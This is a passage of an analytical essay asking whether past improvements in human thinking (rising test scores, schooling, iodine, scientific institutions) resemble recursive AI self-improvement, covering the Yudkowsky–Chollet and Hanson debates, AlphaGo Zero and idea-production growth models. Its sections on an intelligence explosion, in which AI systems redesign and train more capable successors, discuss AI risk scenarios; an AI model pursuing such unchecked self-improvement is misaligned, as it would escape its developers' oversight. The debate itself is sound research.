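Psychologists usually discuss these doubts in terms of g, a statistical factor that summarises how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Pietschnig and Voracek found smaller gains on the tests they considered closest to g, and concluded that g had apparently not risen. But they assumed that knowledge tests are closest to g and reasoning tests furthest from it, and many psychologists rank them the other way round.

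Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, studied the scores of 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, tested between 1957 and 1999 with three successive versions of a children's test. They used the same data to estimate how closely each part of the test was related to g. Overall scores rose by about 3 points a decade. On eight of the eleven parts, the gains differed from what a rise in g alone would predict, though the differences were small to moderate. Some psychologists call gains that don't follow g "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues reply that iodine deficiency and brain injuries don't lower abilities in proportion to g either, and nobody dismisses the harm they do.

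That is a good reply, but it doesn't establish how much the gains help research. Physicists in 1900 already reasoned about abstractions, so spreading the habit to everyone else would enlarge the pool of possible physicists more than it would improve the best ones. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that Denmark's gains from the 1950s to the 1980s were largest among low scorers. If other countries followed the same pattern, that would help explain why Flynn found no renaissance.

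### Falling scores

The rise in intelligence test scores has stopped or reversed in several countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries and an analysis that found them in 13 countries worldwide. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg compared Norwegian brothers born between 1962 and 1991. The rise, the turning point and the fall all appeared within families. This counts against explanations that depend on which families have more children, since brothers share the same parents. Their later summary, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame*, leaves the cause open.

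Part of the fall in Norway may come from the test itself, which the armed forces have not changed since 1954. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, traced the fall mainly to the test's word and number questions, and found that changes in general ability did not explain it. Some of the words have gone out of use, and people who carry calculators get less practice at arithmetic. But old vocabulary can't explain why German students did worse at reasoning with figures between 2012 and 2022, as Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) report in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects*. Reading, which schools teach directly, has declined too. In most industrialised countries, 15-year-olds read less well in 2025 than in 2022, according to Sawchuk (2026), in *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam*.

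### What a year of school adds

More intelligent children tend to stay in school longer, so comparing graduates with people who left early would exaggerate the effect of schooling on intelligence. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) included only studies that accounted for this. Its 42 data sets cover more than 600,000 people and use three kinds of comparison.

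| Who is compared | IQ points per extra year of school | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar earlier test scores who stayed in school for different lengths of time | 1.2 | The earlier scores correct only partly for ability |
| People affected and unaffected by a law that lengthened schooling | 2.1 | The result applies mainly to pupils who would have left early |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 | Nobody has checked whether the gain lasts into adulthood |

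A Norwegian reform of the 1960s is an example of the second kind. It added two years of compulsory schooling. Municipalities introduced it at different times, so researchers could compare young men from places with and without it. They estimated that each extra year of schooling raised scores on the armed forces' test by about 3.7 points.

For adults, the safer estimate is one or two points per year of schooling. Americans born in 1951 spent about six years longer in education than those born in 1876. If the effects of each year add up, which nobody has established, the extra schooling raised scores by about 7 to 13 points. Rogeberg told Science Norway that better schools probably caused much of the earlier rise in scores. Pietschnig and Voracek agree that schooling contributed, but doubt that it can explain the large gains in reasoning.

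Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study testing whether the IQ points people gain through schooling improve their work. Future researchers probably benefit more from what they learn in school, such as the mathematics they need for physics, than from the extra IQ points.

### Iodine

Schooling works through the brain's ordinary rules for learning, so it doesn't change Yudkowsky's protected level. Iodine is harder to reconcile with his argument, because the thyroid gland uses it to make hormones that a fetus needs for normal brain development, and a deficiency can do lasting damage.

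In 1924 American companies began selling iodised salt to prevent goitre, a swelling of the thyroid. In *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017) compared people born before and after iodised salt was introduced, in places naturally poor and rich in iodine. They used army records from the First World War to identify where deficiency had been common. Their proxy for intelligence was whether the army of the Second World War had assigned recruits to its air forces, which required higher test scores. They estimated that the most deficient quarter of the population gained about 15 IQ points, which averages to nearly 4 points across the whole country, or roughly a decade of the Flynn effect.

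The estimate is indirect, because it infers scores from assignments. But *When It Rains It Pours*, by Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues, also found a lasting effect when it compared states with high and low iodine deficiency. Exposure to iodised salt before birth raised later income by 11%, mostly through its effect on young women.

So medical research had changed how human brains develop, although the doctors were trying to prevent goitre. But the gain came from correcting an iodine deficiency, and people who already have enough iodine don't become cleverer by taking more. Correcting the deficiency also caused a sharp rise in deaths from thyroid disease among older people in deficient areas.

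### Journals, universities and laboratories

Scientists' working arrangements changed far more than their brains did. In 1610 Galileo announced his discovery of Saturn's odd shape in an anagram, so that if someone else later reported it, he could reveal the solution and prove he had been first. Until then, nobody could build on his work, and the astronomer Johannes Kepler misread the anagram as a message about the moons of Mars. The first scientific journals, founded in 1665, let scientists claim a discovery by explaining it publicly.

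The First World War offers a test of how much this exchange matters, because it cut many scientists off from research in enemy countries. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on research from home. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals and produced less Nobel-nominated work. The war harmed science in many other ways, but there is no obvious reason why that harm would have fallen more heavily on scientists who had relied on foreign research.

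The case that peer review sped up discovery is weaker. *Nature* did not send every paper to outside referees until 1973, when science had already been growing quickly for centuries. Reviewers can recognise good work to some extent. Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that, among medical research projects funded by the US government, those with better scores from reviewers led to more citations and patents. But reviewers disagree a lot. When a machine-learning conference had two committees judge the same 166 papers in 2014, one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

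Research universities changed how scientists trained. In the 1820s Justus Liebig, a chemist at Giessen in Germany, began teaching students by having them do research in his laboratory. One of them, August Wilhelm Hofmann, later taught William Perkin, who accidentally made a purple dye from coal tar in 1856. An industry grew up around such dyes, and German dye companies hired university chemists and built laboratories for them. By 1912, chemists at one of these companies, BASF, had tested about 2,500 substances in some 6,500 experiments to find a catalyst for making ammonia, a search that a professor with a few students could hardly have matched.

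The effect of these institutions is hard to separate from the effect of having more scientists. Michael Andrews, an economist, compared American towns that got a college with towns that narrowly missed getting one. The college towns later produced considerably more patents, but graduates and professors took out only a small share of them. Much of the gain seems to have come from people moving in. Company laboratories are even harder to assess, because a company that could afford one was usually already doing well.

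### The subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*

Countries with more education are richer today, but historians have usually thought that education mattered little for the Industrial Revolution. Squicciarini and Voigtländer's *Knowledge elites, enlightenment and industrialisation* quotes Joel Mokyr and Hans-Joachim Voth, who credited "the ingenuity and technical ability of a minority" rather than the skills of ordinary workers.

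*Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2014) measures this minority by subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a French collection of scientific and technical knowledge that began to appear in 1751. The data cover more than 7,000 subscriptions in 193 cities. Once France began to industrialise, cities with more subscribers per head grew faster. More literate cities were more developed, but literacy did not predict growth. The paper explains the difference with a model in which workers' skills help them use existing technology, while entrepreneurs' knowledge helps them improve it. A survey of French firms in the 1840s fits this explanation, because knowledge elites raised productivity in the industries where technology was advancing.

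Subscribing was expensive, and most subscribers were neither scientists nor manufacturers. The subscriptions indicate where educated people interested in useful knowledge lived, and those places may have had other advantages that the researchers could not measure. But Squicciarini and Voigtländer found that cities with more subscribers also had more scientific societies and showed more inventions at the 1851 World's Fair, which makes it more likely that the subscriptions measure something relevant.

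If the result is right, raising average skills may do little for invention by itself. The result is weaker evidence that better minds matter, because subscribers per head measures how common knowledgeable people were, and a city could have many of them even if none were unusually able.

### Did better researchers make better researchers?

Pietschnig and Voracek describe one proposed loop, in which prosperity pays for education, education raises intelligence, and intelligence brings more prosperity. Heiner Rindermann, the psychologist who proposed it, later found that education raises prosperity more than prosperity raises education, so the link from prosperity to education, which the loop needs, looks weak.

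Test scores rose fastest between the world wars. If a generation is 30 years, the average gain over the century was about 8 points per generation, and the pace since the mid-1970s gives about 7. In some countries scores are now falling. In a feedback loop above the threshold, each generation's gain would produce a larger gain in the next, so scores should have risen faster and faster. Scores are a poor measure of research ability, but they don't show this pattern.

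The evidence about researchers themselves is better. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors, so some German mathematics departments lost their best people while others lost nobody. Waldinger used the dismissals to measure how a department's quality affected its doctoral students. An increase of one standard deviation in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and of eventually becoming a full professor by 10.

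Better researchers therefore seem to train better researchers. But professorships are limited, so one student may get a post that another would have had, and these figures probably overstate the gain to mathematics as a whole. For the loop to grow, each generation would have to pass on its whole advantage and add to it. Nobody has measured research ability well enough across generations to say what share gets passed on.

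Researchers have also improved their methods. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher developed randomised experiments while working on crop trials. Doctors could then give a drug to patients chosen at random and compare them with the rest, so that differences between the patients would not distort the result. This was a feedback loop in the sense that research had improved how people make medical discoveries. But about twenty years passed between Fisher's early work and the first well-known randomised drug trial, published in 1948. Knowing which drugs work also does little to help anyone invent the next research method.

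### The burden of knowledge

Longer training can also be a sign that research is getting harder. In a 2009 paper on the "burden of knowledge", the economist Benjamin Jones argued that each generation of researchers has to learn more than the last before it can add anything new. Researchers can study longer, or they can learn a narrower subject and work with people who know the rest.

Jones found signs of both in American patents. Inventors' age at first patent was rising by about six months or more per decade, and inventors were working in larger teams and switching fields less often. His separate study of Nobel laureates and great inventors found that they began producing major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning, and did not make up for it by producing more after middle age.

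Suppose scientists used to start original research at 25 and retire at 65. A scientist who now starts at 33 and retires at the same age has 32 years for research instead of 40, so she must achieve 25% more per year to match her predecessors' total. She knows much more than they did, but she needs a good part of that knowledge just to begin new work.

The collapse of the Soviet Union allowed a test of Jones's idea. It suddenly gave Western mathematicians access to a large body of results, especially in the fields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis found that mathematicians outside the Soviet Union then began to work in larger teams in those fields, compared with fields where Soviet work had added less. Jones's argument predicts this if people respond to having more to learn by dividing it up.

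Some new knowledge reduces the burden, though. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell needed twenty equations to describe electricity and magnetism. Oliver Heaviside cut them to four in the 1880s, which left students with less to learn. But scientists now start their careers later, which suggests that such simplifications have not kept up with the growth of knowledge.

Specialization and teams offset more of the burden. A biologist who works with a statistician doesn't have to master statistics. Jones, with Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi, studied nearly 20 million papers and found that teams increasingly produce the most cited work. In science and engineering, two-author papers received 1.3 times as many citations as single-author papers in the 1950s, and 1.74 times as many in the 1990s. Because that is still less than double, pairs earned fewer citations per person than single authors, unless working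 together also let them write more papers. Citations are a rough measure of value, and some problems need skills that no single person has. But team members also have to spend time explaining things to each other that one well-informed person would already know.

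## Are culture, schooling and AI self-improvement the same kind of process?

Language, schools and scientific institutions all changed how people find things out, and each made some later changes easier. Several critics of the intelligence explosion therefore see self-improving AI as the continuation of a very old process. When Yudkowsky's post on recursive self-improvement appeared on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2008, a reader objected that brains had always shaped later brains through people's choice of mates, and that computers were already helping to design computers. The reader still expected a dramatic change once humans "drop out of the loop" and stop slowing it down.

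### A loop that was already running

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, made a fuller case in a November 2017 essay, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". He argued that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, tools and other people. Someone with great potential 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. People with very high IQs today do not take over the world. Chollet concluded that improving a mind by itself would achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt achieves little if nothing else changes.

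Chollet thought that the ability to design AI lies mainly in books, computers, mathematics and the internet. People have long used these tools to improve the tools themselves, so he thought the feedback loop already existed and better brains would not change its character. Many other systems also use their gains to grow further. Robots help to make better robots, empires use conquered land to conquer more, and investors reinvest their profits. Chollet argued that none of these systems grows explosively, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks or counteract the growth. His main example was science, which he thought had advanced at a steady pace despite exponential growth in its resources. He wrote that physicists made about as much progress between 1900 and 1950 as in the following fifty years.

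Yudkowsky replied the next month in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that the world is full of self-improvement if the term covers any process with a positive loop somewhere in it. But loops differ enormously in speed. The neutrons in a fission bomb also form a positive loop, and they multiply far faster than a human neuron can fire. He called Chollet's mistake "precedented, therefore harmless", the same reasoning someone could use to dismiss the danger of a supernova because people already live with hydrogen bombs.

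Yudkowsky is right that a feedback loop's age is little evidence of how fast a new version would run. This doesn't show that AI's loop would be fast, and he wrote that he was only judging Chollet's arguments, not making the full case for an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky also thought that a glance at world GDP refuted Chollet's claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially. But Chollet was mostly discussing scientific progress, and Yudkowsky broadly agreed with him about that in recent decades. He blamed human bureaucracies and did not expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble. His agreement is a large concession, because he offered no evidence that bureaucracies were the cause. If discoveries have become harder for any researcher to make, they would be harder for an AI too.

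### Minds and tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share much of Chollet's view. They point out that modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate. They attribute this change to knowledge and tools, and conclude that biology does not limit human ability.

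Yudkowsky starts from nearly the same facts, but expects improving the thinking part to be new and powerful. History can't settle this disagreement, because brains have varied so little. Similarly, if every field on a farm gets the same rain, a farmer can compare the fields to learn what fertilizer does, but not what doubling the rain would do.

Chollet wrote that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment. He guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but used ordinary computers, progress might be 50 times as fast. If they instead kept their ordinary brains and got computers 1,000 times faster, he guessed that progress would be at most five times as fast. Nobody has measured either number. Even his guess for faster brains gives Chollet's bottlenecks a large role, since researchers would lose 95% of the possible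 gain, but a fiftyfold speed-up would still be substantial.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding objects to the claim that AI would be the first technology to improve what does the improving. Engineers already rely on software for calculations that no human could do, so the design process already uses superhuman abilities. In a separate post, Vinding wrote that he sees the brain as a collection of tools, with no special thing called intelligence underneath, which would mean there is no sharp boundary between a mind and its tools. Yudkowsky could accept that description and still say that the brain is the one essential tool nobody has been able to redesign.

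Vinding was responding to a conversation between the writers Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, which included the argument that tools increase how much someone can achieve by being cleverer than the competition, so a cleverer AI would have more of an advantage in a technologically advanced society. Vinding answered that everyone else would have those tools too.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI, as opposed to people working alone. But this comparison matters only while the people contribute something. In chess, as they acknowledge, a human partner can hardly do better than accept the computer's moves. They think few real tasks are like chess. In election forecasting, for example, they believe trained teams with simple tools are already close to the best possible accuracy, because much of the outcome depends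 on chance.

Scott Alexander replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that there was no reason for evolution to have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that they had never been talking about unaided brains, and that better data and training could raise the limit for people too. Chance may well limit election forecasts, but it gives less reason to expect a limit in AI research, where a better method can keep producing better results.

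### AlphaGo Zero

Chollet expected civilization as a whole to create superhuman AI. He thought that such an AI, working alone, would be no more able than a single person to design a better AI. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind had just built to play the board game Go. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had first learned from records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules.

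The program used a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who would win. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, and the search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. The program trained the network to suggest the moves that the search had found and to predict the winner. The improved network made the search stronger, which supplied better moves for the next round of training. The program began with random play and played about 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

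Yudkowsky argued that civilization had also taught itself, since people had no outside teacher for science. If one system could surpass everything people knew about Go, he saw no strong reason why a more general system couldn't surpass what they know about reasoning or science.

Chollet had denied that general intelligence exists at all. He cited a theorem that no method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that most of those problems have no pattern to learn, whereas the real world has many. His illustration was Laplace's rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a chance of

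(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

of being heads. After four heads and no tails, for example, this is 5/6. The rule eventually learns any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts 73% heads. But if heads and tails alternate perfectly, it keeps predicting about 50%, while a person soon notices the pattern. Yudkowsky saw Laplace's rule, AlphaGo Zero and a human as progressively more general learners, with no sharp break between them.

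AlphaGo Zero shows that a single system can overtake a body of knowledge that took civilization centuries to build, but it is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky himself did not count it as an AI that redesigns itself. It improved its network using a learning method that people had designed, and it never changed that method. Its gains also shrank as it grew stronger.

Go is also an unusually convenient subject because its rules never change, a computer can simulate them perfectly, and every game produces a winner. Chemists can't use self-play to find out whether a catalyst works. Humanity may have taught itself, but much of what it learned came from experiments that could go only as fast as the physical processes involved. Even in Go, self-play left weaknesses. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a strong program trained in a similar way,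 using a strategy that another program had found.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast game-playing programs with self-driving cars. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the cars. This loop resembled self-play, but it took over two decades instead of a few hours because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Alexander replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the delay came from how much data the software needed, and future AI might need much less. That is plausible, although a teenager starts with years of experience seeing and moving. A car that learned in twenty hours would still have to drive a very long way to show how rarely it crashed.

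AI research falls somewhere between Go and driving. A computer can check in seconds whether a piece of code runs, but testing whether a new training method improves a large model may take weeks and many chips.

### Bottlenecks outside the mind

Vinding's main example of an existing feedback loop is Intel, which he takes from a 2010 piece by the engineer Ramez Naam. Yudkowsky had used the same company to illustrate weak feedback. Naam thought that Intel's chips and its design work did reinforce each other, but that positive feedback usually runs into negative feedback. He noted that the percentage growth of both Intel and Google had slowed as they became larger.

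Company growth is poor evidence about feedback in design, because a company's sales can slow after it has reached most of its customers, even if its products keep improving. Vinding's own argument is better. If a million times as many agents suddenly started writing AI software, they would soon need more chips and electricity, which depend on the rest of the economy. The question would then be whether the whole economy could grow explosively. Vinding accepts that economic growth has sped up before, but he takes recent trends in growth and hardware as reasons for doubt.

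Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet, that intelligent agents often find ways round bottlenecks, also applies here. He wrote that this is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. But finding a way round a bottleneck takes time. If a new chip factory takes years to build, a cleverer designer can reduce the number of chips each experiment needs long before anyone can increase the supply. How much this helps depends on how wasteful the experiments were to begin with.

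Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI development to increase gradually, and note that developers already rely heavily on AI. Woodside (2023) collected such cases in *Examples of AI Improving AI*, including AI systems that designed circuits for graphics chips or replaced human feedback in training. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more research means faster progress. The number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, but in fields with more papers, it is harder for new ideas to displace established ones.

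Alexander agreed that there would be no single moment when self-improvement begins. He also forecasts a smooth curve, but a very steep one, which he compared to the face of Mount Everest, a continuous slope that nobody would want to ski down. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, similarly objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies.

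Narayanan and Kapoor responded that Alexander had misidentified the point of disagreement. They wrote that even if AI could improve its own design, it could not remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. This claim concerns how much a feedback loop can achieve in the world. Someone could accept it and still believe that the loop inside an AI laboratory is unlike any earlier one.

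### One insight or many details

Another reason Hanson doubted the loop is that he thought minds, like cities, have so many interdependent parts that no one could safely redesign them all at once. In *Is The City-ularity Near?* (Overcoming Bias, 2010), he imagined someone discovering a deep theory of cities. By one estimate, land in the New York area was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how people had organised themselves there, and nobody fully understands why that organisation works so well. A team with the right theory could design a far better city, make trillions, use the money to improve the theory and eventually take over the world. Nobody worries about this, he wrote, because good cities come from getting many details right.

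A reader named Karl objected that building a better city requires moving millions of tons of material and persuading people to relocate, while building a better AI requires rearranging very little matter. A great city also does little to make its residents better at designing cities. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that an AI design is equally useless without hardware to run it and people who bring it their problems.

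Karl was right about copying. A company that has trained a new model can run it in existing data centres and offer it to users over the internet, but no one can copy a city like New York this way. Modern AI also weakens the argument from details. Training a neural network adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so nobody has to work out each one. A mind may therefore depend on a huge number of details and still improve quickly if an automatic process can find them, whereas city planners have no comparable process.

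Hanson took the argument further in "The Betterness Explosion" (2011), where he compared the search for a general theory of intelligence to a search for a general theory of "betterness". He wrote that such theories can exist "but are unlikely to add great power". A critic who quoted that sentence in the comments on Overcoming Bias called the comparison ridiculous, because no one mechanism could improve tea, cars and planets, whereas different kinds of thinking might well share a mechanism. Another reader thought that a theory was unnecessary, because someone with a mind in software could add a few neurons, see whether it ran mazes better, and keep the change if it did.

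That reader's guess is closer to how AI has developed, since researchers have made large gains by testing changes without a full theory of why they work. But those gains have come from many separate improvements, which fits Hanson's view. In these posts, Hanson was arguing against only one kind of AI speed-up. In his book *The Age of Em*, he describes it as a "local" explosion, in which one small team finds a single big innovation in AI software (passage reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). Many companies could still speed each other up through small steps.

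*Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) discusses a similar argument by Hanson, that firms are already superintelligences but improve only slowly. A firm can hire, train and reorganise its employees, but it can't redesign their brains, so the example of firms leaves open what would happen if they could.

### Five tests

The word "self-improvement" covers processes that differ in several ways, and the table compares six of these processes. The entry for AI describes the case where AI systems do the research. The entries for culture and schooling simplify evidence that is often disputed.

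| | Does it change what does the thinking? | How much can people change? | How long is one round? | Can every worker get a copy of the gain? | Does the gain help find the next one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Yes, through learning and perhaps slowly through genes | Concepts and habits of thought | Years for a child to learn | No, each child has to learn it | Yes, because people can share ideas |
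| Writing | A little, as reading retrains parts of the brain | What people can store and look up | Years to learn to read | Texts, yes; understanding, no | Yes, because people can build on old results |
| Schooling | Yes, through learning | Knowledge, skills and some test scores | About a generation | No, each pupil has to study | Somewhat, through better-trained teachers and researchers |
| Scientific method | Mostly how people use their minds | Procedures for testing ideas | Often decades between major new methods | Slowly, through training | Yes, though more for facts than for new methods |
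| Computers | No, they take over parts of the work | The parts that machines do | Roughly two years per generation of chips | Yes, for software | Yes, in chip design and simulation |
| AI | Yes | Code, training data, learning rules and weights | Minutes for some software, months for a large model | Yes, if there are enough chips | Yes, but nobody knows how strongly |

The clearest difference in kind between AI and earlier ways of improving people is that AI can be copied. A great physicist can write a textbook, but each student needs years to absorb it and may never become as good. As Yudkowsky told Chollet, every newborn human has to start from scratch. A copy of a trained AI has all the original's skills from the moment it runs. Ordinary software can also be copied, but it did only parts of the research while people did the rest.

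AI also differs in kind because its developers can change more of the mind than culture or schooling can. People can learn new concepts, but nobody has been able to rewrite the rules by which their brains learn. AI developers can choose a different learning rule or build a larger network. This difference matters only to the extent that AI does the research. If people still choose the experiments and judge the results, those jobs still depend on brains that nobody has been able to redesign in this way.

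Being able to change a mind is different from knowing which change to make. The developers of trained networks understand the training program fairly well, but not most of what the billions of resulting weights do. The network doesn't understand them either. It could read the file that contains its weights and learn little more from it than a person learns about their own thinking from a brain scan. This is not what one reader of Hanson's 2011 post expected, which was that an AI would arrive in a culture that already understood in detail how it worked.

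An AI may not need to understand its weights to improve on itself, because it can write a better training program and use it to train a successor. That program is much shorter and easier to understand than the list of weights. But without a theory that predicts how a change to the program will turn out, the AI has to train a model to see whether the change helped. Not understanding the weights therefore makes each round of improvement longer and more expensive.

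An AI might be able to recognise a successor more intelligent than itself, just as a weak chess player can tell who won a game between grandmasters. Another reader argued that it could not, because it could judge only minds like its own. Judging a successor is a real problem where good work is hard to recognise, as with a research idea whose value may not be clear for years.

The three processes differ only in degree in how long a round takes. In a 2008 comment reproduced by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky used "recursivity" to mean how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought it helped to explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and did not see why AI should have more of a cumulative advantage than a team of people with tools. Software can shorten the round a great deal,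 but large training runs still take months. According to Forethought, growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time per round quickly approaches zero. Growth much slower than that could still be faster than any in economic history.

We don't know whether AI passes the last test. That depends on the strength of the feedback, which Yudkowsky treated as the central problem in 2013. A better AI should find the next improvement more easily, but its developers have already used up one of the easier ones. An AI could pass the other four tests and still improve more slowly over time if the remaining improvements became harder to find faster than the AI became better at finding them.

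## In growth models, does it matter whether researchers become better or more numerous?

Economists have long studied similar opposing forces in ordinary research, where discoveries become harder to make while researchers become more numerous and perhaps better. They describe these forces with an idea-production function, the equation in a growth model that relates new knowledge to research input and existing knowledge. With some estimates of its terms, they can use the equation to work out roughly how strong a feedback loop through better researchers would have to be to overcome the growing difficulty of discovery.

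### The idea-production function

A common version of the equation is

dA/dt = c × (qN)^L × A^p.

A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is the rate at which it grows. Economists usually measure A by productivity, meaning the part of output that extra workers and machines can't account for. N is the number of researchers, q is their average quality, and c is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent L measures duplicated work. If L is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of discoveries. If L is 0.5, doubling the researchers yields only 1.41 times as many discoveries, because some researchers find the same things. The exponent p measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old discoveries help, as calculus helped physics, and negative if new discoveries mainly get harder because the easy ones have already been made.

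Paul Romer's 1990 model of growth amounts to setting both exponents to 1. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to the number of researchers, so a fixed number of them produces steady growth forever, and doubling their number would double the growth rate. In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones who wrote about the burden of knowledge) objected that industrialised countries employed far more researchers than before but were not growing faster. He proposed a version in which p is below 1.

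Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of knowledge:

(dA/dt)/A = c × (qN)^L / A^(1 − p).

This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If N grows at a rate n and q at a rate g, the top grows at L(n + g). The bottom grows at 1 − p times the growth rate of knowledge. The long-run growth rate of knowledge is therefore

L(n + g)/(1 − p).

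Steady growth thus requires the number or quality of researchers to keep rising. If both stay fixed, knowledge still accumulates, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares American productivity growth with research effort since the 1930s. It estimates effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products, such as software, by the earnings of college graduates. Effort rose 23-fold, or about 4.3% a year, while productivity growth fell somewhat, so growth per unit of research effort fell by a factor of 41.

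If quality is constant, the long-run formula implies that research effort has to grow (1 − p)/L times as fast as knowledge. Assuming no duplication, so that L is 1, the estimate of this ratio for the whole economy was 3.4 in the 2017 draft and 3.1 in the published version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The published estimate makes p about −2.1. With effort growing at 4.3% a year, knowledge then grows at about 1.4%.

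The draft also gives figures for particular fields:

| Field | Ratio of effort growth to knowledge growth |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 |
| Companies listed on the stock market | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Cotton yields | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 |

(The negative figure for cotton means that, by one measure, research became more productive.)

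Chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, because doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But they have the lowest positive figure in the table, 0.2, which is the annual fall in research productivity (about 7%) divided by the annual growth in transistor density (about 35%). Research productivity fell quickly because the number of chip researchers grew so fast, even though each gain in density made the next one only slightly harder.

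These estimates are fragile. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that researchers often don't know which inputs to count. Progress in chess programs, for example, might depend partly on the few people who work on the leading programs, on everyone who studies game-playing software, and on faster computers for testing. In many cases, no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

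Changes in researcher quality are another problem. A field that expands quickly may have to recruit weaker researchers than it already has. If average quality fell by 1% a year while effort rose by 4.3%, the real research input grew by only about 3.3%, and the ratio would be 2.4 instead of 3.1. If training made researchers 1% better each year, the ratio would be 3.8. Both rates are invented, but the same data can support quite different conclusions about how much harder ideas have become to find, depending on how researcher quality changed.

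Ideas don't always get steadily harder to find, either. Bloom and colleagues found that the years of life saved per cancer publication rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling.

### A one-off improvement

Suppose a new kind of training made every researcher twice as good overnight, and their quality then stayed at the new level. With L = 1, p = −2.1 and researcher numbers growing at 4.3% a year, the equation gives the following path:

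| Years after the improvement | Growth of knowledge per year | Knowledge compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | the same |
| 10 | 2.1% | 10% higher |
| 30 | 1.6% | 19% higher |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% higher |

Growth doubles at first, because researchers who are twice as good make discoveries twice as fast. But they also use up the easier discoveries sooner. Growth gradually returns to its old rate, but knowledge stays about 25% higher than it would have been.

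Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, argued that U.S. growth had depended on a long series of increases in schooling and research employment, even though it looked like steady long-run growth. Output per hour grew by about 2% a year between 1950 and 1993. Over the same period, the average schooling of American adults rose from about 8.5 to 12.5 years. In the five large economies that did most of the world's research, the share of workers employed as researchers more than quadrupled.

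Jones calculated that the rise in schooling accounted for 32% of American growth, the rise in the share of researchers for 49%, and growth in the total number of workers in the five countries for only 16%. In his model, only this last source can continue indefinitely, because people can't spend more than their whole lives in school and research can't employ more than the entire workforce. Once schooling and the share of researchers had levelled off, growth in output per hour would eventually fall to about 0.3% a year. With middling values for the exponents, productivity growth would halve in about 26 years.

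He was cautious about treating this as a forecast. Much of America's growth in the nineteenth century came from rising investment, which also could not continue forever. When investment levelled off, schooling and research replaced it as sources of growth, and growth did not slow.

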